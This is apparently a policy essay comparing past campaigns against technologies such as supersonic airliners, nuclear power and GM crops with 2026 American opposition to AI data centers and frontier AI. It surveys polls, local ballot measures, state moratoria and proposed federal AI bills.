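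Allies therefore look close to necessary, but they are not enough. The evidence that they matter goes beyond eight cases. In Kolb's comparison of 18 countries, conflict among elites, such as party leaders, officials and business leaders, was one of four factors that determined how far protest cut nuclear programmes. Sweden may be an exception because the Centre Party, unlike Germany's Greens, did not stay loyal, but many other differences between the two countries would explain a single exception just as well. Sweden also arguably belongs with the stopped cases if only new reactors count as survival.

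A halt seems to require a veto point. Opponents of the SST, Zwentendorf and Europe's GM crops only had to prevent a payment or an approval. Nobody could have closed all of Germany's running reactors that way, so opponents there needed a government and a parliamentary majority willing to act. That is harder to get, which may partly explain why reversals are harder than halts.

Some conditions may substitute for others. In *Protest and Opportunities*, Kolb looked for combinations of conditions that accompanied large cuts in nuclear programmes, and found that sustained protest succeeded either where it had elite support and the public opposed nuclear power, or where political institutions were open. If that is right, a movement without allies can still win in a country that gives it enough ways to obstruct a technology.

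### Conditions the survivors shared

All eight technologies depended on public money or permits, so this condition cannot explain why only half of them survived. It may still be necessary for opposition to stop a technology, because the table contains no technology that needed neither. The main alternative is consumer pressure, which made Shell give up its plan for the Brent Spar. Large buyers also made Monsanto give up its GM potato in the United States. In both cases customers could easily switch to another product.

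The loss from giving up the technology was bearable in all four stopped cases, and would have been in France and Sweden too. Giving up nuclear power costs a country money, but its neighbours do not gain power over it by keeping their reactors. In 2008 a pro-nuclear Italian government put the cost of Italy's exit at more than €50 billion, which *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) puts at about €1.8 billion a year. Three years later, after Fukushima, 94 percent of voters rejected that government's plan for new reactors. It is less clear that the loss would have been bearable for the other two survivors. French leaders considered dependence on American aircraft a serious loss, and American farmers would have had to compete with GM growers in Argentina and Brazil. But none of the eight technologies would have let a rival dominate a country that gave it up.

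### Trigger events, costs and timing

A trigger event helps, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Austrians rejected Zwentendorf without one, and France and Sweden kept their reactors after Chernobyl. The table counts as a trigger any event that could have turned people against a technology, whether or not it did. Otherwise the condition would be partly circular, since people tend to call an accident a turning point only if something changed afterward. Koopmans and Duyvendak make a similar objection to research on protest after disasters. They list serious nuclear accidents of the 1950s and 1960s that drew little attention at the time, including the contamination of a huge area in the Urals and a partial meltdown in the United States.

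After Chernobyl, the number of protests rose steeply in Germany and slightly in France and Switzerland. It did not change in the Netherlands, where only a few dozen people came to the rallies. German opponents were already campaigning against a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before the accident. The Dutch movement was weak, and the government, which faced an election, quickly postponed its decision on new reactors. A trigger event seems to increase protest where opponents are already organised and have a specific decision to oppose. It can also affect policy where few people protest, since the Dutch government postponed its decision before many had done so.

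Weak economics made the SST easier to stop, but the Concorde survived with much the same weakness, and the other three stopped technologies had reasonable economic prospects. It is also hard to tell whether poor economics causes opposition or results from it. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (2001) argues that the American movement arose because the industry was already in trouble. Changes in financial and energy markets threatened the industry in the early 1970s, and politicians who defended it gave opponents a visible target.

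AI Impacts describes how opposition can also keep a technology expensive. Manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them, so opponents who prevent reactors from being built also keep the price of later ones high. American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts mainly blames stricter safety rules for the increases, and is unsure whether activists intended that result.

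Opponents have a better chance early, when few people depend on a technology and the substitute is still in use. All three halts came before heavy use. German opponents won after heavy use had begun, but they needed 36 years. The Concorde survived even though it had the same substitute as the SST and met opposition at a similar stage, so these two conditions are not sufficient either. At the beginning, a few scientists may be able to hold a technology back. According to AI Impacts, climate researchers treated geoengineering as taboo until the editor of a major journal broke it in 2006. Within two years the number of papers on geoengineering had grown more than twentyfold.

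### How little eight cases can prove

Elite allies separate the stopped technologies from the survivors with only one exception, if the Concorde's disputed mark counts as absent, but this could be chance. If a coin toss had decided every mark in the table, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one of the eight conditions separated the two groups with no more than one exception. The real marks are also open to bias, because anyone who fills in such a table knows how each case ended and will tend to notice allies where opponents won.

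Kolb criticises earlier studies of protest for drawing more causal conclusions than they had observations. Eight cases are too few to establish the effects of eight conditions, let alone of their combinations. The cases are also not fully independent. Anti-nuclear movements across Europe shared arguments, slogans and a smiling sun badge, and French activists helped occupy the site at Wyhl.

The table includes the stopped technologies because opponents won and the survivors because they make good comparisons, so it can't show how often opposition succeeds. It is more useful for ruling out simple rules, because a single case can show that opponents can win without a trigger event or that a project can survive a poor business case. Showing that allies are necessary would take many more cases, preferably scored by someone who didn't know the outcomes.

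### Suleyman's claim and Harrison's reply

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, doubts that anyone can hold back a technology like AI for long. In *The Coming Wave*, he argues that "proliferation is the default" for general-purpose technologies, which lead to many other inventions and spread through the whole economy. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, Japan shut out the world for almost 300 years, and imperial China refused British machines, but all three eventually gave in. Suleyman sees nuclear weapons as an exception because they are extremely hard to build, but only a partial one because the world has still come close to nuclear war.

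Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, accepts that the world will almost certainly end up building any technology that offers a strong strategic advantage. But Suleyman's own examples show that this can take a very long time, and Harrison thinks even a short pause in AI development could be vital. Harrison also rejects the comparison with other general-purpose technologies, because restraint depends on who develops a technology, what they and their governments gain from it, and why other people resist it. Individual inventors developed the telephone and the car engine, whereas a few very rich companies build the leading AI models, amid rivalry between the United States and China. Many of AI's opponents fear a catastrophe more than the loss of their jobs, so Harrison compares them with campaigners against nuclear weapons rather than with the Luddites, the English textile workers who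 smashed machines.

This is a better way to choose precedents than asking whether two technologies are both general-purpose. But it does not necessarily favour the opponents, because a rich company or a government that fears falling behind can resist pressure much better than a lone inventor could.

The stopped technologies in the table fit part of each view. Europe's rejection of GM crops shows that a large, rich region can refuse a profitable technology for a generation. But farmers elsewhere kept planting GM crops, and other countries kept building nuclear reactors after some stopped. Supersonic airliners disappeared everywhere, but mainly because they lost money.

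Harrison's example of nearly worldwide restraint is CFCs, the chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators that damaged the ozone layer. Environmental groups publicised the danger from 1974, the United States began to ban CFCs in 1977, and governments agreed on deep cuts in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Conditions for restraint were unusually good. By one estimate, even if no other country had joined, the treaty's limits would have cost the United States $21 billion and brought it about $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. DuPont, a leading producer, also realised it could profit from selling substitutes.

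Nuclear weapons are a better test of whether countries will give up something of strategic value. Sweden could have built them by the late 1950s but formally abandoned its programme in 1968, after public opinion and much of the governing party had turned against it. In Kazakhstan, a mass movement forced the Soviet Union to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989. Kazakhstan inherited a large Soviet arsenal in 1991 and had given it up by 1995. But both countries probably gave up less than it seems, because a small Swedish arsenal might have drawn the country into a war without deterring one, and the United States paid for much of the work of removing Kazakhstan's weapons.

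In a comment on Harrison's article, Mikhail Samin objected that no industry in these cases could have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that policymakers did not see any of the technologies as uniquely important for competing with other countries. Harrison replied that German utilities stood to gain about €73 billion from the 2010 extension, and that some Swedish politicians had considered nuclear weapons uniquely important for national security. These examples show that opponents have beaten very large interests, but Harrison agreed that AI may be more strategically important than any of these technologies.

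### Harrison's estimates

Harrison also estimated how much protest, including open letters and other public advocacy, raised the chance of each outcome.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate targets, 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a geoengineering experiment | 30 to 60 |
| European moratorium on GM crops | 30 to 50 |
| President Reagan's move towards nuclear arms control, 1980s | 20 to 40 |
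| German nuclear phase-out, 2011 to 2023 | 10 to 30 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a geoengineering experiment | 10 to 30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5 to 25 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons | 5 to 15 |
| End of Sweden's nuclear weapons programme | 1 to 15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1 to 10 |

These ranges, which Harrison calls confidence intervals, are one person's judgments after two to five hours of research on each case. The GM estimate rests on more research, because Harrison also wrote a longer study of those protests. The two geoengineering experiments illustrate the evidence behind the estimates. Researchers at Harvard put a SCoPEx test flight in Sweden on hold about a month after environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, demanded its cancellation. SPICE's lead scientist blamed a conflict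 of interest over a patent, so Harrison gave protest less credit in that case. Harrison warns that the research may have missed important history, and discloses having taken part in several AI protests.

A reader, Jobst Heitzig, found a mistake in the measure. Harrison had first defined the effect of protest as 100 percent minus the chance that the outcome would have happened anyway, which assumes that protest made the outcome certain. If protest raised the chance of a moratorium from 50 to 70 percent, Harrison's formula gave an effect of 50 points instead of 20. Harrison agreed and redefined the effect as the difference between the chances with and without protest. It is unclear whether the ranges changed, so they may still be too high.

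The estimates also depend on how much of the opposition one imagines removing. For Germany, 10 to 30 points seems reasonable for the 2011 protests alone, since the coming election and the 2002 law were already pushing Merkel towards an exit from nuclear power. It is much too low for the whole movement since Wyhl, which had led to that law. For GM crops, 30 to 50 points looks low if it is meant to cover all public opposition, because without opposition the EU would have had little reason to stop approving them.

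Harrison looked for technologies that had faced both protest and some restraint, so the list leaves out clear failures of protest, such as the campaign against French nuclear power. At best, the ranges estimate how much protest contributed to known successes, so organisers can't use them to predict how likely a new protest is to win.

### Larger collections of cases

Maas has gathered about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned, though many still need proper study. Some involved no opposition. For example, English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. In the essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas names several features that seem to have helped a country or organisation hold back on its own. These are long and uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, control of the work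 by a single institution, and public dislike of the technology. The SST had all of these features. GM crops in Europe had only the public's dislike, since several competing companies already had seeds to sell. The other features therefore can't be necessary.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. It looks for cases where someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. This excludes projects that their owners dropped simply because they were losing money. So far AI Impacts has investigated only nuclear power, geoengineering and deliberate-infection trials. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists GM crops and CFCs among the plausible cases that still need investigation.

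The nuclear study is the most useful of the three for finding these conditions because it compares countries that rejected the technology with France, which embraced it. It concludes that political decisions can determine whether a country uses a technology, and that small groups can block a single project and then build a national movement on that success. American opponents built one after stopping a reactor at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s. Maas's list is much longer, but it contains only technologies that somebody held back, so even 160 well-studied cases could not show how often such efforts fail.

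## The fight over AI data centers in the United States

Companies train AI models and answer users' requests in data centers, which are large buildings full of computers. In 2026 opposition to new data centers became a major issue in American politics. Local resistance stopped 16 projects between July and September, New York paused permits for the largest data centers, and on 3 November voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But companies are still building on an enormous scale, and President Trump supports them. The fight is not over, so any conclusion about how long these stops will last is provisional.

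### What a data center needs

The biggest data centers use as much electricity as a large city. Fifty megawatts (MW), the size at which New York's pause begins, would supply about 40,000 average American homes. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 1,820 MW for Stargate Frontier, a site under construction in Shackelford County, Texas, which would be enough for about 1.5 million homes. The utility often has to build new transmission lines and substations for such a site. Cooling the computers can take a lot of water, and a campus can cover hundreds of acres.

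Data centers need several state and local approvals, and no federal agency approves a project as a whole. Cities and counties decide whether farmland can be rezoned for industry. State agencies issue environmental permits, such as those for generator exhaust, and state regulators oversee what utilities charge. Councils and legislatures grant the tax breaks that many developers ask for. Opponents therefore have many chances to block a project, often before officials they know personally, but a win usually stops only that project. In the EU, by contrast, five governments could hold up a GM crop across the EU's entire territory.

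A town's authority over data centers depends on state law. South Dakota passed a law that lets local governments regulate or ban them, according to MultiState, a company that follows state legislation. In Marana, Arizona, opponents submitted about 2,800 signatures for a referendum on a 600-acre data center campus, but the town clerk ruled them invalid, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026).

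### Bills, water, noise and AI itself

Electricity bills are probably the opponents' most useful issue, because they affect people who live nowhere near a site. When a utility builds lines and power stations for a data center, regulators may let it recover part of the cost from all its customers, and the extra demand can raise the price of electricity. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) quotes an organiser in northern Florida who heard about utility bills and data centers at almost every door. In Georgia, where bills had become a contentious issue, Democrats won two seats in 2025 on the five-member commission that regulates utilities. They won a third in November 2026 and took control of the commission for the first time since 1996, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

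People who live near a site also complain about noise from cooling fans and generators, pressure on local water supplies, air pollution and the loss of farmland. Mahoney traces much of the movement to Black-led groups in Memphis, which challenged the pollution from a data center owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, but residents of northern Virginia were fighting data centers before xAI came to Memphis. Tax breaks cause resentment too. In Texas the projected cost of the sales tax exemption for data centers is approaching $3.3 billion, and Ruddock quotes an organiser who says rural voters compared that money with the schools the state was closing.

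Opinion has turned against data centers in the United States. In September 2025, 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome one nearby (Fortune, 2025). In a 2026 UMass Amherst poll, only 11 percent said they would support an AI data center in their community (Whalen, 2026, *Voters across the country reject data centers*). The two polls worded the question differently, so support may have fallen by less than these figures suggest. In October 2026, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In NBC's exit poll that November, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

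It is much harder to say how many of these people object to AI itself. In the same exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two. Local hearings don't separate them well either. A planning board can consider noise, traffic and water, but it can hardly refuse a building permit because AI might take people's jobs, so some Americans who dislike AI probably talk about water instead. European governments did much the same when they cited weeds and insects while voters were worried about GM food.

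How long the opposition lasts depends partly on whether people object to a data center's local effects or to AI itself. A company can answer complaints about bills, water and noise by paying for its own power, using closed-loop cooling (which recirculates the water) or moving to a more remote site. Critics reply that data centers this large can strain local water supplies even with efficient cooling. None of these measures would satisfy someone who does not want the AI built at all.

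### How the trackers count

The most quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of 2026, together worth roughly as much as those blocked or delayed in all of 2025. The second-quarter figures appear in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For the third quarter, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives a count by another tracker, Relae, which covers only cancelled projects.

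| Months in 2026 | Tracker | What it counted | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

These numbers shouldn't be added up, because a company that loses a zoning vote in February, waits for a new hearing in May and gives up in August could appear in all three rows. A delayed project may also still go ahead, as many delayed American reactors did. Relae left out delays, so the smaller number in the last row doesn't mean that opposition faded. Its count of cancellations was more than double the seven it found a year earlier.

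The dollar values are even less reliable than the project counts. They come from developers' announcements and may cover several years of construction, with or without the computers. For example, Stanciuc lists Meta's planned data center in Piqua, Ohio, at $1 billion and up to 1,400 MW. A data center that large would normally cost tens of billions with its chips, so the announced sum probably covers only the buildings or a first phase.

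According to TechSpot, more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began following in the second quarter were blocked or delayed in that quarter. The share among all planned data centers may be lower, because Data Center Watch looks for opposition and is more likely to notice a project once somebody opposes it.

Relae's count is better evidence of who stopped the projects. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and ended four more through zoning bans. The developers withdrew the other five. Opposition may have been only one reason for those withdrawals, since a developer can also fail to get a grid connection, a customer or a loan. Developers also sometimes consider several sites for one data center and would have dropped most of them anyway. Opposition has therefore prevented fewer data centers than the totals suggest, but nobody knows how many fewer.

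### Maine's veto and New York's pause

Maine nearly became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on large data centers. Its legislature passed one in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). The idea may come back, because Maine's next governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause.

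New York's legislature passed a one-year data center moratorium on 4 June 2026, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, as Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* reports. Governor Kathy Hochul, who was running for re-election, did not sign it at once. On 14 July she issued a narrower executive order that paused state environmental permits for data centers able to use 50 MW or more. The order exempted projects whose applications officials had already accepted as complete. It also exempted data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, and it did not affect local permits, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*.

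Hochul said the pause would last about a year, but the order sets no end date. It runs until a state agency finishes a study of how data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities, according to the law firm Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026). The pause would probably end in the summer of 2027. The legislature's own bill was still awaiting Hochul's signature in early September, according to Hughes's *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (2026).

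New York gave up less by pausing permits than a state like Texas would have, because the largest data centers had mostly gone elsewhere. But interest was growing fast. By May 2026 companies had asked to connect nearly 12,000 MW of large new loads to the state's grid, with more than two thirds of those requests made in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Many such requests never lead to a building. In Hughes and Chayes's *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York* (2026), business leaders and a construction union say they expect the state to lose investment and jobs.

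### Port Washington, Wisconsin

The first local referendum to restrict data centers took place on 7 April 2026 in Port Washington, a city of about 13,000 people north of Milwaukee. The developer Vantage Data Centers already had a large project there, which Trump supported. A residents' group, Great Lakes Neighbors United, collected about 1,000 signatures to put an ordinance on the ballot, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). Voters approved the ordinance by 2,710 to 1,371.

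Port Washington's ordinance requires voters to approve any tax increment financing deal that exceeds $10 million, a decision normally left to the city council. It does not mention a ban. American cities often use this kind of financing to help developers. The city pays for roads, sewers and other works, or repays the developer for them, and covers the cost with the extra property tax from the new buildings.

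The vote gave residents a veto only over subsidies for future data centers. It did not affect the Vantage project, as Katzenberger (2026) notes in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*. A company can still build there if it pays for the works itself and gets its other permits. Cutting off public money ended the American supersonic airliner, but withholding a subsidy would do much less to stop AI data centers, because the companies behind them are among the richest in the world.

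### The votes of 3 November

By the November elections, opponents elsewhere were asking for much more. Of the 41 local measures, 21 were in Ohio and seven in Illinois. In Ohio, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, and five other communities, including Piqua and Urbana, banned all data centers. Voters elsewhere approved temporary moratoria or rules that require a public vote on big projects. Some measures were advisory, so officials can ignore them.

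In Piqua, a city of 20,000, voters also removed the mayor and two other city commissioners who had backed Meta's project. The recall may influence officials in other towns more than the ban does. The ban may not stop Meta, because American courts often protect developers from new local rules if they already hold permits or have started to build.

Altogether, 77 percent of voters sided against data centers, according to Mahoney. In some places a "no" was the vote against data centers, so Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), one of the trackers, sorted every answer into "restrict" or "allow". The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects in general.

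The opponents' record of 40 wins out of 41 somewhat exaggerates their strength, because citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures, presumably mostly where they expected to win. The polls suggest that opponents would have won in most other places too, though perhaps not by three to one.

The more serious limit is that a developer who loses in Sunbury can still look for a site in any Ohio town without a ban. Campaigners had also proposed a statewide ban on data centers above 25 MW, for which they needed 413,487 valid signatures by 1 July, but the November ballot contained only local measures.

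Opponents also gained elite allies on election day, when Democrats who had campaigned against the build-out won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Ruddock cautions that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and voters were also angry about prices and the Trump administration. But the new governors' promises matter more for the future of data centers than the reasons they won.

### The pause that ended after the election

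On 21 September, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered the state's environmental agency to stop approving permits for data centers. Like New York's order, this created a de facto moratorium. According to *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026), it was the latest of several steps Abbott took to slow data centers before the election.

The pause was incomplete from the start. FracTracker and Public Citizen found 35 permitting actions by regulators in the following weeks, as Baddour (2026) reports in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*. The agency said it was complying, according to Foxhall (2026) in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*. Despite the pause, Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had blamed him for the speed of the build-out. By 18 November the agency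 was reviewing permits again, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

An official who stops a technology only to survive an election can restart it just as quickly. Angela Merkel made her 2011 suspension of Germany's old reactors permanent even after her party lost a state election, because she still had a national election to win, a reason Abbott did not have after his defeat.

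Hinojosa campaigned on a moratorium that would last until Texas passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. She takes office in January 2027, and the legislative session that could pass those laws ends in the middle of that year.

### How the industry and the federal government responded

The industry usually argues that data centers bring jobs and tax revenue, and that blocking them helps China win the AI race. It also spent heavily on the elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is linked to a network of groups that spent millions on races around the country. One affiliate concentrated on Ohio, where the industry then lost all 21 local votes.

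Companies have also begun to bargain. Developers in Texas now have to seek the consent of local communities, which they seldom needed before (Martin, 2026, *Texas Used to Be ‘the Best Place’ to Build Data Centers*). In March 2026, several of the largest technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the power their data centers need. If they keep the pledge, it will weaken complaints about electricity bills but not those about noise or farmland.

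The federal government has mostly helped data center builders. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centers and to make federal land available for them. By August 2026 opposition had already changed the midterm campaign, but he was still defending the industry, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026). After the election some leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium. Trump could veto one until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

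States have more freedom to act, and many have started with the subsidies. CBPP, a research group in Washington, reports that legislators in 41 states introduced more than 300 bills on data centers in 2026, almost twice as many as the year before.

### Has construction slowed or moved?

There is no good evidence yet that opposition has reduced total construction. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion on capital investment that year, mostly on data centers and the chips inside them. The projects that Relae counted as cancelled in the third quarter had an announced value of about a tenth of that. The comparison is rough, because the companies' figure covers one year of spending around the world, while a project's value may cover several years at a single site. A company that cancels a site may also spend the money elsewhere.

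Opponents could win in dozens of small towns and still block less electrical capacity than a few sites like Nexus Hubbard add. That Texas site, which is under construction and meant mostly for Anthropic, has a planned capacity of 6,400 MW. This is more than half the capacity of all the requests in New York's queue, and most of those projects would probably not have been built even without the pause.

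Data centers are also unusually easy to move. Someone in New York can use an AI model that runs in Texas or Norway and hardly notice the difference. A state that refuses data centers loses construction jobs and tax revenue, but its residents can still use AI. The state therefore gives up little by refusing, which helps opponents win, but a local victory does very little to slow AI.

Companies have more trouble relocating data centers when many places refuse them at the same time. According to Goldman Sachs, the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity. The restrictions would not block all of it, and sites already under construction would mostly go ahead. But electricity is scarce in many of the remaining states, and a company that has to start again elsewhere can wait years for a grid connection. Companies could also build abroad, although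 Data Center Watch now finds similar campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa. If Hinojosa stops new permits in Texas in 2027, companies will have to replace more sites than any town's ban has forced them to.

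## Which conditions hold for advanced AI models

Opponents of advanced AI have most of the public on their side, and since 2023 they have gained allies in Congress. They are much weaker on money, foreign rivals and time. The table applies the eight conditions from the earlier cases to frontier models as of December 2026. It assumes that opponents want a halt, in which American companies would stop developing models more capable than today's. Withdrawing models already in use would be a reversal, which would probably be much harder.

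| | Veto point | State control | Elite allies | Substitute | Weak economics | Trigger event | Bearable loss | Early stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Disputed | Disputed | Present | Disputed | Absent | Present | Disputed | Disputed |

Weak economics is the only condition that clearly doesn't hold. Some investors may lose money on AI, but more than a billion people use it, so opponents can't count on the industry running out of customers.

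### What the public wants

Far more Americans worry about AI than look forward to it. In June 2026, 52 percent said its growing use in daily life made them more concerned than excited, while only 9 percent were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021. Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, and the overall figure has hardly moved since. Adults under 30 are the exception, with their share rising from 29 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2026. Concern about jobs is probably a large part of the reason, since 71 percent of Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

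Most people also think AI is moving too fast. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 64 percent said so, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while only 8 percent said it was moving too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In another poll, half of voters said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026, 65 percent, including majorities of both parties, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

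It is harder to say how many people want to stop AI development, because their answers depend on what the poll asks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that the technology is safe. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 68 percent of voters backed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar for an AI pause and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters in another survey opposed companies building superintelligence. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which covers another September 2026 poll, reports that Americans want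 to slow development, not stop it. Someone who wants slower and safer AI can support a pause until safety is proven without wanting a permanent end to development. Support for a slowdown therefore looks solid, but support for a lasting halt looks much weaker.

AI also ranks low when people have to choose one issue. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1 percent of Americans named the advancement of computers and technology in 2026, while 26 percent named the government and 17 percent inflation. About 4 in 10 voters in the November midterms considered the economy the top issue, and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). But voters can care about an issue without ranking it first. In 2023, Harrison pointed out that fewer than one in 200 Americans named AI as the most important issue, but that no more named Medicare or Social Security.

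Worried voters also have no clear party to switch to yet. In the poll Labow describes, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Sixty-seven percent disapprove of Trump's handling of AI, which gives the Democrats a reason to make AI a party issue.

### Pause campaigns

The first public protests against the most powerful AI models took place in 2023. Groups such as PauseAI demanded a moratorium on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. That year, Harrison compared these groups with Europe's anti-GM campaigners and concluded that their main weakness was a lack of political allies. Few policymakers thought AI might threaten human survival, and it was unclear whether any supported a pause. Harrison also noticed that worry about AI can make politicians less willing to pause, since those who expect very powerful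 AI soon may want their own country to build it first.

Harrison was more optimistic about the size of the protests, because Europe's GM campaigners got a lot of publicity from small stunts, such as occupying Monsanto's headquarters dressed as superheroes. Harrison found no anti-GM demonstrations of tens of thousands of people in the late 1990s. Harrison advised the pause groups to talk about injustice, because reasoned arguments about risk rarely bring people onto the streets, and to look for allies, perhaps among artists. Harrison also suggested that the groups could disrupt prominent AI events, but said they should not sabotage chip production. Boycotts looked unpromising, because AI developers cared less about short-term profit than biotechnology companies had. AI also has no equivalent of the supermarkets, which could drop GM soy at very little cost.

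The movement was still small in late 2025, when Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* described its disagreements over strategy. Until then, most people who worried about advanced AI had worked inside companies, governments and research groups. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said its protests were often very small because people who understand the problem "tend to not like protesting". A few activists went on hunger strike, including one who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices.

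Anton Leicht, a researcher, argues that a mass movement would probably end up with simplistic demands and discredit the more careful organisations. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, thinks experts underestimate the public and that confrontational groups sometimes help moderate ones. For example, most people disliked it when the British group Insulate Britain blocked major roads, but home insulation became a bigger issue and moderate groups then won policy changes. Violence would be far more likely to hurt the cause, and most AI activists reject it.

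The movement's bigger problem may be agreeing on a demand. Screenwriters who fear for their jobs, people who live beside a data center and researchers who fear extinction want different things, and some researchers think the complaints about water use are exaggerated. Europe's opponents of GM crops were just as mixed, but they could all agree on keeping the crops out. A pause on more powerful models could be a similar shared demand, but it wouldn't help a screenwriter whose employer already uses AI or a family with a data center next door.

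### Allies in Congress and in the companies

The lack of allies that Harrison found in 2023 is no longer the main obstacle. Besides Sanders and Casar, several members of Congress now back serious limits on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

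| Proposal | Main backers | Who would test models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Government could block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Every advanced model needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government staff inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block them |

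The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills. It would let the government make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other resources go into developing them. The government could also require a minimum of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban AI research that runs without people. Maloy is the only Republican behind the current version of any of the three bills. Jay Obernolte, another Republican, led the first version of the FRONTIER Act with Trahan but has not formally joined the revised one.

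These allies mostly want to regulate frontier AI, and only the Sanders and Casar bill would stop it outright. But later opponents could use a law that lets officials refuse a model, as opponents of GM crops used the EU's 1990 law.

Congress has drafted AI bills quickly but has been slow to advance them. The first FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft to a bill with sponsors from both parties in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Over the summer, 11 AI bills got through committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should bring more votes, but Trump could still veto whatever passes.

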